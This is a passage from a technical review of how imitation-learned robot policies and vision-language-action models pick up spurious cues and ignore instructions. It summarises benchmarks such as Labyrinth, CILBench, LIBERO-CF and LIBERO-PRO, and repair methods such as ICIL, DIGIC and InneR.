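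Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also require the policy to be capable of the intended task in the test setting. In the invented example, policy B takes mugs from the blue counter to the dishwasher when the user asks for the rack. This doesn't prove that B could have reached the rack from there. To test this, the developer could fine-tune B on a few demonstrations of the missing combination. Under a provisional definition that Shah and colleagues use, B already had the skill if it learns the combination much faster than a policy that starts from scratch.

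### Checking what people infer

In an imitation benchmark, the demonstrations may not determine the goal, a difficulty that reinforcement learning avoids. The problem shows up in a test by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which shows that it preferred colour to shape. That preference was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines rather than yellow things, and someone who had watched only the training runs couldn't know which the designer wanted.

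Toyer and colleagues required each goal to be one that a person could infer from a handful of demonstrations. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) tested this kind of inference with people. Their benchmark has 35 tasks in which a simulated robot slides coloured shapes around a table. Some are simple, such as moving all red objects to the bottom left corner. Others have conditions, such as moving the circles if there is a triangle and the boxes if there isn't. In one demonstration, the robot moves a green circle only because it is in the way, and the observer has to realise that this isn't part of the task.

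Twenty-four people watched one video of each task and wrote down what they thought the task was. They then watched two more videos and revised their answers. The researchers excluded one person who had misunderstood the survey. They judged whether each answer described the same task as the true explanation. They called the share of correct answers the comprehension rate.

A small, informal survey compared people with the paper's own method, RIR, in which a vision-language model suggests possible explanations as short programs. A planner then checks how sensible the demonstrated behaviour would be under each explanation, and the model uses the results to improve its suggestions. People understood more tasks than RIR did from the same number of demonstrations, and the gap was larger on the hard tasks. But RIR with three demonstrations did better than people with one. People also made mistakes,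 so a policy's failure on one of these tasks isn't always evidence that it learned a shortcut. The survey tested only whether people could describe the tasks, not whether they could carry them out.

One of the tasks was to move the smallest object to the centre. After one demonstration, RIR's leading guesses were to move the triangle, all orange objects, or the orange triangle to the centre, all of which fit the demonstration. After three demonstrations in different scenes, its leading guess was to move the smallest object by area. If a tester gave a policy only the first demonstration, then tested it on a scene with a large triangle and a small circle, marking it wrong for moving the triangle would penalise a reasonable inference.

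Test scenes can also be too lenient. For example, a robot that has inferred "top right corner" will pass a test where any top corner counts as success. After three demonstrations of the easier tasks, RIR's explanations led to success in 59% of new scenes. Explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model RIR was built on, led to success in 22% when it was used without the planner. Both success rates were higher than the corresponding comprehension rates, and Zandonati and colleagues conclude that success can overstate how well a robot has understood the task.

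In the mug benchmark, the developer could show people the matched demonstrations, including the button presses, and ask where the mug should go when someone presses the rack button at the blue counter. If nearly everyone chooses the rack, the test is fair.

### Labyrinth

A policy can score well on some older benchmarks by crude memorisation. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025), in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning*, recorded one sequence of expert actions in MountainCar and replayed it in 100 new episodes. The average reward was −104.9, compared with −106.5 in the original episode, and anything above −110 counts as solving the task. On Hopper, they looked up the most similar recorded situation at each step and repeated the expert's action, which gave a reward of 3530, compared with the expert's 3536. De Haan and colleagues and Spencer and colleagues used both tasks, but high scores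 on them are weak evidence that a policy can cope with a new setting.

Gavenski and Rodrigues built Labyrinth, in which an agent sees a maze from above and moves one tile at a time. A tester can change the walls, the start or the goal while keeping the rest fixed. The program checks that no maze structure occurs in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. It also provides the best action for every tile, so a tester can find exactly where a policy goes wrong.

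Each set in the main experiment had 100 mazes of five by five tiles. The start was always at the bottom left and the goal at the top right, so only the walls changed. The table gives the percentage of mazes that each method solved. BCO and IUPE learn from recordings that don't include the expert's actions.

| Method | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 37 | 6 | 2 |
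| DAgger | 57 | 5 | 4 |
| GAIL | 61 | 9 | 3 |
| BCO | 70 | 2 | 3 |
| SQIL | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| IUPE | 75 | 21 | 5 |
| BC, trained ten times as long | 100 | 41 | 34 |
| BC with a larger image network | 100 | 56 | 53 |

The first six rows are weak evidence about how the methods compare under shift, because no method in those rows had fully learned the training mazes. BC went from solving 2% of test mazes to 34% with longer training, and to 53% with a better network. Gavenski and Rodrigues conclude that imitation methods still don't learn to navigate. The best result still has a large gap in performance between training and test mazes, but the gap depends too much on the network and the training time to be a fixed property of imitation. A benchmark should always report performance on the training settings, as this one does.

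IUPE's fall from 21% to 5% is odd, because both sets contain mazes that were not in its training data. Perhaps its settings happened to suit the validation mazes. Whatever the reason, a developer who uses one set of shifted scenes to choose between policies needs another set for the final score.

Because the goal stayed in the top right corner, this experiment would not detect a policy that heads for that corner rather than for the goal. Moving the coin in CoinRun exposed this kind of shortcut. Labyrinth can test for it by moving the goal while keeping the walls fixed.

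### CILBench

In MAGICAL and Labyrinth, the agent can see most of what changes. *CILBench*, by Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, focuses on influences that the agent can't see. Its first release contains only the four-legged robot's maze, with the hidden wind and the compass that the wind deflects. Ordinary BC and GAIL received all the available inputs, including the compass. The causal versions used the same networks and training, but only the inputs selected by an approximate form of the backdoor test. The table gives success rates over 1,000 runs in the medium maze.

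| Policy | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Expert | 89% |
| Causal BC | 67% |
| Causal GAIL | 47% |
| Ordinary BC | 0% |
| Ordinary GAIL | 0% |

In CILBench, as in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, the choice of inputs mattered more than the choice of algorithm. That paper also compares the same policies with and without a change in the wind, which CILBench doesn't do.

Tagor and colleagues describe such tests as difficult to design because the hidden influence has to be strong enough to make ordinary imitation fail, but the learner must still be able to recover the expert's behaviour from what it can see. The unlabelled fork would be a poor benchmark because every method would send half of the carts to the wrong exit. CILBench's designers chose the wind and the faulty compass by hand and leave unknown influences to future work.

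### From simple worlds to kitchens

In a simple world, a tester can change one factor at a time. In MAGICAL, a block can turn from red to blue while everything else in the image stays the same. In a kitchen, replacing a blue counter with a white one also increases the reflected light, and raising the counter changes both the camera's view and the arm's reach. The tester then needs a control that reproduces the side effect without the intended change, such as a brighter lamp over the blue counter to reproduce the extra light without the color change.

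The designers of a simulated world can also list every factor, since they put them all in, but no one can list every factor in a real kitchen. A policy might rely on a cable at the edge of the picture, so it helps to also test it in some entirely new kitchens. If it passes every single-factor test but still goes to the wrong destination in a new kitchen, either the list of factors is incomplete or some factors matter only in combination.

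MAGICAL's policies learned from ten demonstrations per task, while a VLA starts with knowledge of objects and language from pretraining, so MAGICAL's 2020 scores can't be used to predict how well current robots would do. VLAs also allow one clean test outside simulation, the counterfactual instruction, in which the tester keeps the scene exactly as it was in training and changes only what the robot is told to do.

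## Testing whether a policy follows the goal it is given

A developer can record an instruction with every demonstration and still end up with a policy that doesn't use it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain this with a bound from information theory. For an instruction ℓ, an image v and an action a,

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction adds about the action once the learner has seen the image. It is also the most that the instruction can lower the average log loss in behavioural cloning. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If each kitchen in the data appears with only one task, that uncertainty is zero, and reading the instruction can't lower the loss.

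A few demonstrations of other tasks change this only a little. If a scene has 20 demonstrations of one task and one each of two others, the remaining uncertainty is 0.53 bits, a third of the 1.58 bits for three equally common tasks. A policy that always does the main task is right in 20 of 22 runs.

Lian and colleagues argue that zero uncertainty prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction. The bound doesn't prove this, because it describes the data and not the trained policy. VLAs nevertheless tend to ignore the instruction, and *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason. An instruction gives the network a few dozen tokens (the units of input it processes), while the camera images give it hundreds or thousands. Only a test can show whether a particular policy ignores the instruction.

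### Removing the instruction

The simplest test is to remove the instruction and measure how much the success rate falls. Both teams did this on LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tasks. In three suites, each scene goes with one task, but in LIBERO-Goal all ten tasks share a scene. Fang and colleagues removed the instruction from three policies that had trained with it, which were π₀, its successor π₀.₅, and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA. Lian and colleagues trained a VLA that never received an instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent.

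| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Removed for the test | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 | 69.1 |
| π₀ | Given | 96.8 | 98.8 | 85.2 | 95.8 | 94.2 |
| π₀ | Removed for the test | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| π₀.₅ | Given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| π₀.₅ | Removed for the test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 | 51.7 |
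| Lian and colleagues' VLA | Given | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| Lian and colleagues' VLA | Never given, even in training | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 | 71.4 |

On LIBERO-Goal, three of the four policies were right about 10% of the time, roughly the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random. On the other suites, the scene alone was often enough to identify the task.

Training a policy without instructions mainly tests whether the benchmark requires following them. If such a policy does well, a high score on that benchmark is poor evidence that any policy follows instructions. On 24 tabletop tasks for a simulated humanoid in the RoboCasa benchmark, Lian and colleagues' policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials when trained without instructions and 47.8% when trained with them.

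They also trained on two large collections of real robot data, where the final loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the training data, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary VLA built on the same framework succeeded in 55.2% of trials. The instructions therefore evidently helped on varied data.

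The results of removing the instruction from a trained policy are harder to interpret. Success may fall simply because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input. High success doesn't prove that the policy ignores instructions either. In the invented mug benchmark, policy A follows the button, but it could sensibly default to the dishwasher if nobody presses one at a blue counter. π₀ doesn't follow instructions properly once the objects move, even though its success falls steeply when the instruction is removed.

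### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

A counterfactual instruction avoids these difficulties, because the policy receives a real instruction that disagrees with the scene's usual task. Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of such instructions, LIBERO-CF, from LIBERO's scenes. It has four suites:

- CF-Spatial has 15 tasks with objects that were only part of the background in training.
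- CF-Object has ten tasks that name a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long has ten tasks with several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD has 15 tasks with objects that did not occur in fine-tuning.

They ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the gripper touched the right object and whether the robot completed the task. They scored each run twice, once against the requested task (faithful behaviour) and once against the task that the policy had learned in that scene (biased behaviour). The gripper can touch both objects in one run, so the two touch rates can add up to more than 100%. The table shows averages over the four suites.

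| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched training object | Completed requested task | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π₀ | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the old task far more often than the one in the instruction. π₀.₅ succeeded most often on CF-Spatial (24.4%) and least often on CF-Object (5.8%). X-VLA, a smaller model, has a misleading average because it succeeded in 47.6% of runs on CF-Long but in less than 5% on each of the other suites.

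π₀.₅ sometimes touched the requested object but still failed the task. It finished about 93% of the training tasks whose object it touched, but only about 43% of the requested ones (completions divided by touches). Some of those touches were probably accidental, but the gap suggests that the policy was also less able to carry out the new tasks.

To find out how much the old target distracted the policies, Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions again.

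| Policy | Touched requested object, before → after | Completed requested task, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
| π₀ | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π₀.₅ | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |

π₀.₅ could therefore do the requested task in at least 54.4% of runs, and in more than half of those the old target had been keeping it from doing so. Removing any object also leaves fewer things to grasp by mistake, and a control in which the tester removes an unrelated object would show how much that matters.

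The problem also occurs on a real robot. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π₀.₅ on 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and one demonstration of each of two other tasks. They then gave the robot each instruction ten times.

| Request | Main task in training | Went for requested object | Completed request | Went for main task's object | Went for third object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The left cup | The middle cup | 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
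| The right cup | The middle cup | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| The Fanta can | The Coke can | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| The mustard | The tape | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The Pringles | The tape | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The three cups were identical, so picking up the left one needed hardly any new skill, yet the robot usually took the middle one. With the Pringles, the robot usually chose the correct object but failed to pick it up. The success rates were nearly the same (one out of ten for the left cup and two out of ten for the Pringles), but the causes of failure were different.

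Some errors involved the order of steps. After training on "put the apple on the tray and then put the banana on the tray", the robot often still put the apple first when the instruction reversed the order. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, it frequently added the banana anyway.

### Moving the object that the instruction names

Changing the instruction shows whether a policy defaults to the scene's usual task, but a policy that responds to the change may still have learned the wrong meaning for the words. Suppose the red mug was on the left and the blue one on the right in every demonstration. A policy could learn that "red mug" means "reach left", and it would pass any test in which the mugs stay in those positions.

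The original LIBERO benchmark tests policies on their training tasks, with changes in position so small that people can hardly see them. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the look or size of objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the background, which makes it possible to test whether a policy follows the goal it is given. Testers can combine any of these changes except a change of task, which could make the combination impossible to carry out.

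When Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' positions, the success rates of OpenVLA and π₀ on LIBERO-Goal dropped to 0%, and that of π₀.₅ dropped to 38%. In other trials, they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup, and the robot picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, the gripper closed where the bottle had been. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements as before.

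The earlier study concluded that the policies had memorised their training. The follow-up, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), reports the same patterns but adds that they do not establish memorisation alone. An arm that returns to the old place could be following the scene or the instruction.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with two tests on six VLAs, recording where the gripper first closed. In the first test, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object without changing the instruction. Five of the models went to the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 runs and never to the object itself. π₀.₅ went to the old position in 121 of 200 runs and to the object in 42.

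In that test, the old place was the usual destination for both the scene and the instruction. The second test therefore kept the scene as it was in training but requested a different object in it, using an instruction that the policies had learned in another scene, where that object stood elsewhere. This made the scene's usual target, the requested object's old place and its current place three different spots.

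| Policy | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π₀-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% | 3% |
| π₀ | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 18% | 78.5% | 1% | 2.5% |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly take what Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut, in which the arm goes to the usual target regardless of the instruction. The three π models mostly take an instruction shortcut, in which the arm goes to a place memorized for the given instruction instead of to an object in the image.

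This also explains why π₀ did so badly without an instruction. It needs the instruction to determine where to go, while OpenVLA-OFT can get the place from the scene. A policy's performance can therefore drop sharply in the first test even if the policy never searches for the named object.

The results for π₀.₅ seem to conflict with those from LIBERO-CF, where it usually did the task it had learned in that scene. Zhang and colleagues repeated three of the LIBERO-CF suites and got almost the same success rates as Fang and colleagues, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason is that many LIBERO-CF instructions were new to the policy, so it had no remembered location for them and may have relied on the scene instead.

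Success also depends on how far the object has moved. In another test, Zhang and colleagues moved objects to new positions and left their old places empty. π₀.₅ reached all the objects that had moved less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved further. For π₀, the figures were 42.5%, 0% and 0%. A tester who moves the target by only a few centimetres may therefore wrongly conclude that a policy looks for the object from the start, when it only corrects its course near the end.

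### Cutting connections inside π₀.₅

The behaviour doesn't show whether π₀.₅ failed to locate the moved object or located it and went elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues first looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each of the others. In π₀.₅, attention from the tokens of an object's name followed the object to its new position, where it was 6.4 times the average for the image. In four of the other models, attention to the new position was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average.

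High attention doesn't prove that the information influences the arm, so they also intervened. The instruction can reach the part of π₀.₅ that produces actions by two routes:

- On the grounding pathway, image tokens take in the instruction, and the action tokens then read the image tokens.
- On the direct pathway, the action tokens read the instruction without going through the image.

Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer. They left the image, the instruction and the other route unchanged. They ran 200 trials for each condition on five tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another.

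| Blocked route | Reached the moved object | Reached it, looser count | Went to its old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 43 | 119 | 15 |
| Grounding pathway | 0 | 6 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct pathway | 64 | 104 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 11 | 86 | 8 |

The stricter count excludes successes on two of the tasks, because the object had moved to a spot used for other tasks in training and the arm might have gone there just by repeating a movement it had learned. Runs on those two tasks still count towards the total of 200, so the highest possible score is 120.

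Only the connections changed, so the differences show what each pathway causes. The grounding pathway already helps the arm find the moved object, because without it the arm reached none. The direct pathway draws the arm back to the old place, because blocking it more than doubled the number of reaches. Blocking it also raised the number of completed tasks from 15 to 81, so π₀.₅ already had the skill to pick up many of these objects in their new positions.

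A cut might also change a network's behavior simply by damaging it, but with the objects in their usual places, π₀.₅ still reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials without the direct pathway. Without the grounding pathway, it did so in 213 of 250 trials, compared with 250 for the intact model. That cut therefore did some damage, but far too little to explain a drop to zero.

Another experiment shows what the direct pathway carries. In a task with a carton of orange juice, Zhang and colleagues let the image tokens attend to the true instruction but gave the action tokens an instruction for a second object. In 16 of 50 runs, the gripper first closed where the second object had stood in training. This never happened when the action tokens attended to the true instruction or to no instruction.

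The same cuts did not help π₀. With the direct pathway blocked, it still went to the old place in 198 of 200 trials. Both models usually go to the old place, but π₀.₅ makes some use of the image, which a correction could strengthen, while π₀ apparently makes very little.

### Recombined layouts

*LIBERO-PRO* moves objects, but reaching a moved object may also require an unfamiliar movement. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test that avoids this problem. The robot has to grasp one of two objects, one above the other. Some instructions name a position ("top" or "bottom") and others a colour ("red" or "blue"). Every object and position had occurred in training, and only the pairing of instructions with layouts was new. For example, "red" was paired with a downward movement in training, but the red object was on top in the test.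 The table shows how often each model grasped the correct object.

| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π₀.₅ | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6's average of 52.5% is about chance, but one of its scores was 5%, which is far below chance, so the colour word did affect where the arm went. The model had apparently learned "red" as a direction of movement, which is another instruction shortcut. Being-H0.5 did well whenever the correct object was on top, which suggests a preference for the upper position.

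π₀.₅ often stopped early. The researchers suspect that the word and the image called for opposite movements that cancelled each other out, but they offer this only as a hypothesis.

In another of their tasks, the models had learned to pack a burger followed by either fries or a drink. When asked to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to start with the burger, much as Fang and colleagues' robot started with the apple.

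### Newer models

In October 2026, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reported results for 17 policies. Two of its changes, moving or turning the target and swapping the positions of two objects, correspond to the tests above. The table shows the average result for each change across the suites where it was possible, and also includes the results for reworded instructions.

| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Target moved | Two objects swapped | Instruction reworded |
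|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 36.2% | 5.6% | 94.6% |
| π₀.₅ | 93.3% | 73.3% | 65.0% | 93.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.0% | 22.5% | 2.8% | 90.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 90.4% | 37.9% | 0.0% | 88.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 72.5% | 70.6% | 94.6% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 64.2% | 6.6% | 93.3% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 97.1% |

Among the newer models, MolmoAct2 handled swapped objects about as well as π₀.₅. The others mostly failed, including Cosmos Policy and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

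These figures come from only two tasks per suite, which is too few for a reliable ranking. On the suite with different objects, π₀.₅ succeeded in 56.7% of trials with a swap, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 16.6% over all ten tasks. In their tests, π₀.₅ never reached the milk but reached the orange juice in 28% of runs, so the success rate depends heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes.

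The last column is nearly useless as a test of instruction following, because a policy that ignores the instruction would also pass. OpenVLA-OFT's score of 94.6% with reworded instructions is therefore weak evidence that it follows them.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* scores only success, so GR00T N1.7's score of 0% could mean that the model ignored the instruction, went to a remembered place or dropped the object. *RoboFollow* (2026) scores the robot's intention separately from its execution, in scenes designed so that the robot can't work out the task without the instruction. Performance again fell sharply after minimal changes to the scene or the instruction. *RoboFollow* did not test whether training on more varied layouts would have prevented this.

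### Ignored goal, misread goal or missing skill

To find out why a policy fails, the tester needs a scene in which each possible cause would send the gripper to a different place. Suppose a kitchen's usual task in training was to fetch the yellow mug, and the user now asks for the red mug, which always stood to the left of the sink in other kitchens. The tester puts the red mug on the right and a blue one on the left, and leaves the yellow mug in its usual place. If the gripper goes first to the blue mug, the policy probably learned the red mug's position instead of its color. If it goes first to the yellow mug, the policy probably ignored the request and did the kitchen's usual task.

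| What the robot does | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goes for the yellow mug | It ignored the goal | OpenVLA-OFT in Zhang and colleagues' tests |
| Goes for the blue mug, left of the sink | It misread the goal as a place | π₀ in the same tests |
| Goes for the red mug and drops it | It lacks the skill | π₀.₅ with the Pringles |

Telling these failures apart takes a second run from the same starting position with a different instruction. If the robot still goes for the yellow mug when asked for the blue one, the instruction isn't affecting its choice. If it goes to a different wrong place, the policy uses the instruction but has learned the wrong meaning. A policy that ignores the goal needs training data with several tasks in each scene, while one that treats an object's name as a place needs demonstrations with the object in different places.

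If the robot never goes for the red mug, it is harder to show that it lacks the skill. The tester can remove the yellow and blue mugs and ask again, as Fang and colleagues did with their training objects. If the robot then succeeds, it had the skill. If it reaches the red mug and still fails, the tester should check that the task is physically possible in the new arrangement before attributing the failure to the policy. In six of Zhang and colleagues' 20 tasks on two suites, no method ever succeeded, even though π₀.₅ reached the target in at least 60% of runs in five of those six.

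Runs in which the robot stops halfway, as happened with π₀.₅ in the test with red and blue objects, belong in a separate category because the robot hasn't chosen a destination.

It is also best to keep the counts for each object separate, because a policy can fail on different objects for different reasons. In π₀.₅, attention from the words "alphabet soup" picked out the moved soup, and correcting the two pathways helped the arm reach it. Attention from "BBQ sauce" showed little preference for the sauce, and the same correction made no difference.

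## Reducing a trained policy's reliance on spurious cues

Once a test shows that a policy follows the counter's colour instead of the button, the most direct repair is to record the missing combinations, or to fill some of the gaps with bridge data and edited images. If the robot can practise, the developer can also use trial runs to search for better inputs. Often none of this is possible, because the demonstrators are no longer available or another company owns the robot's model. The remaining options depend on what the developer can still change. If the demonstrations come from several known sites, the developer can compare the sites. With a single dataset, the developer can still change the training loss. If the weights are fixed, the developer can change only how the robot uses them. If none of these methods works, the robot can still learn when to stop.

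### Comparing several environments

Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2023), in *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies*, propose a method for developers who have demonstrations from at least two environments and know which came from where. The method, ICIL, assumes that every observation combines two kinds of features. Causal features s determine the expert's action and behave the same way everywhere. Noise features η don't affect the action, and they behave differently in each environment. ICIL trains networks to separate the two and then clones the expert from s alone. Its training objective has five terms:

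- Invariance: a classifier tries to guess the environment from s, and training adjusts s until the classifier can only guess at random.
- Prediction: s and η together must predict the next observation. The model of how s changes is the same for all environments, while each environment has its own model for η.
- Independence: another network estimates the mutual information between s and η, and training reduces it.
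- Imitation: the usual behavioural cloning loss, −log π(a | s).
- Energy: an additional network gives low values (energies) to observations like the expert's and high values to others. ICIL predicts what the robot would observe after its own action and penalises actions that lead to high energies.

The energy term uses the learned prediction models in place of the environment and is meant to limit compounding errors without having the robot practise.

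Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on three control tasks, including CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. They added copies of some true state variables to the inputs. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by a random factor between −1 and 1 in the test. If the pole leans 3 degrees to the right, the copy is 3 or 6 in training but −1.5 in a test with a factor of −0.5, so a policy that steers by the copy pushes the cart the wrong way. With 1 to 20 demonstrations per environment, ICIL consistently did better than BC and three other methods that learn only from recordings. It also did better in a video game where the picture was tilted ten degrees to the left or right in training and upright in the test.

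The researchers then used hospital records to predict when clinicians put patients on a ventilator. They added an input that matched the clinician's decision in 10% of cases in one training environment, 20% in the other, and 80% in the test. A policy that did the opposite of this input would therefore have matched the clinician in 85% of training cases but only 20% of test cases. ICIL predicted 85.5% of the test decisions correctly, compared with 78.3% for BC. Adding invariant risk minimisation, an invariance penalty from supervised learning, to BC and the other methods generally didn't help and made training less stable in the control tasks.

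ICIL requires environments that differ in the spurious cue but not in anything that determines the action, and it assumes that no hidden variable influences the expert. In all these tests, the researchers created the noise features themselves, so they knew that the environments met the first requirement. With several goals, that requirement is easy to violate. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations at the blue counter go to the dishwasher, compared with 10% at the white counter. The button is then evidence of which kitchen the robot is in, so the invariance term discourages s from encoding the button as well as the colour. ICIL is therefore better suited to experts who share a goal, or to data in which each goal's share of the demonstrations is the same in every environment.

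### When a spurious cue is the same everywhere

Chen, Liang and Lin point out in *DIGIC* (2024) that a feature can also pass the invariance test without being a cause. Suppose two kitchens have different counter colours, but in both of them 90% of the people who press the rack button stand by the sink. Comparing the kitchens shows that colour is spurious but not that position is, because position is linked to the destination in the same way in both. A policy that relies on people's positions will fail in a third kitchen where they stand somewhere else.

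DIGIC instead looks for the causes within a single dataset. Suppose the experts follow the button in 95% of runs, and their mistakes are unrelated to where the user stands. Among runs with the rack button, 95% go to the rack whether or not the user is by the sink, so once the button is known, the user's position doesn't help predict the destination. But among runs where the user stands by the sink, the destination still depends on the button. DIGIC searches for the inputs that stay related to the action whichever other inputs are held fixed.

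To do this for many inputs at once, DIGIC uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of the inputs and the action. Under certain conditions, a zero in the inverse means that two variables are unrelated once all the others are known. Those conditions don't hold for most data, so a neural network computes additional variables that are meant to make the inverse usable. Because the inputs come before the action, DIGIC treats every input still linked to the action as a direct cause. It masks the rest and trains the policy by ordinary BC. In several control tasks, this improved performance in new environments, while performance in the original one stayed comparable to the expert's.

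DIGIC doesn't need a second environment, but it does need some runs in which the cues disagree. If the button and the counter's colour agree in every run, neither adds information once the other is known, so the data can't show which one the experts followed. The method also needs inputs that correspond to separate things, such as a button and a position, which a camera image doesn't supply directly.

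### Ignoring the same changes at similar states

A developer with one dataset can also change the training loss without trying to identify causes. In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that if moving a banana doesn't affect the right action in one situation, it shouldn't do so in a similar situation either. Their method, InneR, penalizes policies that respond inconsistently to such changes across similar situations.

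Suppose the policy turns n input numbers into m action numbers, with n larger than m. Let J(s) be the matrix of derivatives that describes how much each action number changes when each input changes slightly at state s. If all action numbers count equally, a small change Δ in the inputs moves the action by a distance of about

√(Δᵀ A(s) Δ), where A(s) = J(s)ᵀ J(s)

When a policy has more inputs (n) than actions (m), at least n − m independent directions of input change have no effect on its actions at any given state. Under BC, these directions can differ between states, so an irrelevant input may have no influence in one state and a strong influence in another.

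Averaging A over several states reveals such differences. Suppose a policy has one action and two inputs, the goal's position and a lamp's brightness. At one state the derivatives are 1 and 0.5, and at a similar state they are 1 and −0.5. The average of the two matrices is diagonal, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.25. The penalty is the share of the eigenvalues' total that belongs to the n − m smallest, here 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the action does not depend on the lamp's brightness at either state, the penalty is zero.

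For each batch of training examples, InneR goes through these steps:

1. Compute the ordinary imitation loss.
2. Compute J and A at every state in the batch.
3. Measure how similar the states are by comparing the directions of change that affect the policy's action at each one.
4. Group each state with the states most similar to it in this sense. The researchers used groups of eight.
5. Average A within each group and compute the penalty.
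6. Add the average penalty, multiplied by a small weight, to the imitation loss and update the policy.

The groups depend on how the policy responds, not on how close the states are, because the relevant inputs can change during a task. When a robot stacks one block on another, the position of the lower block hardly matters until the robot has picked up the upper one. Dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues prevents the policy from reducing the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything, including the goal. For policies that output probabilities, InneR replaces A with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the whole distribution of actions changes.

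Christie and colleagues tested InneR on a simulated point that moves through four-dimensional space. The input contained the positions of two goals and a switch that determined which goal was active. Each irrelevant input had a correlation of 0.9 with a coordinate of the active goal in the demonstrations and none in the test. They trained an ordinary network on 400 demonstrations and a diffusion policy on 300, and measured the average distance from the active goal at the end of a run. They ran a similar test with a simulated drone that had to land at a target. They also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, with and without the positions of an apple, an orange and a banana among its inputs.

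| Test | BC | InneR |
|---|---|---|
| Two goals, ordinary network: final distance | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Two goals, diffusion policy: final distance | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Drone, ordinary network: successful landings | 77.0% | 88.4% |
| Drone, diffusion policy: successful landings | 59.4% | 76.6% |
| Real robot, no fruit: success | 73.3% | 75.0% |
| Real robot, three pieces of fruit: success | 18.3% | 56.7% |

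Two standard penalties that reduce the policy's overall sensitivity did worse than BC in both the two-goal and drone tests. They weaken the policy's response to the goal as well as to the irrelevant inputs. A version of InneR that treated the whole batch as one group also failed in the two-goal test, where the relevant inputs depend on the switch.

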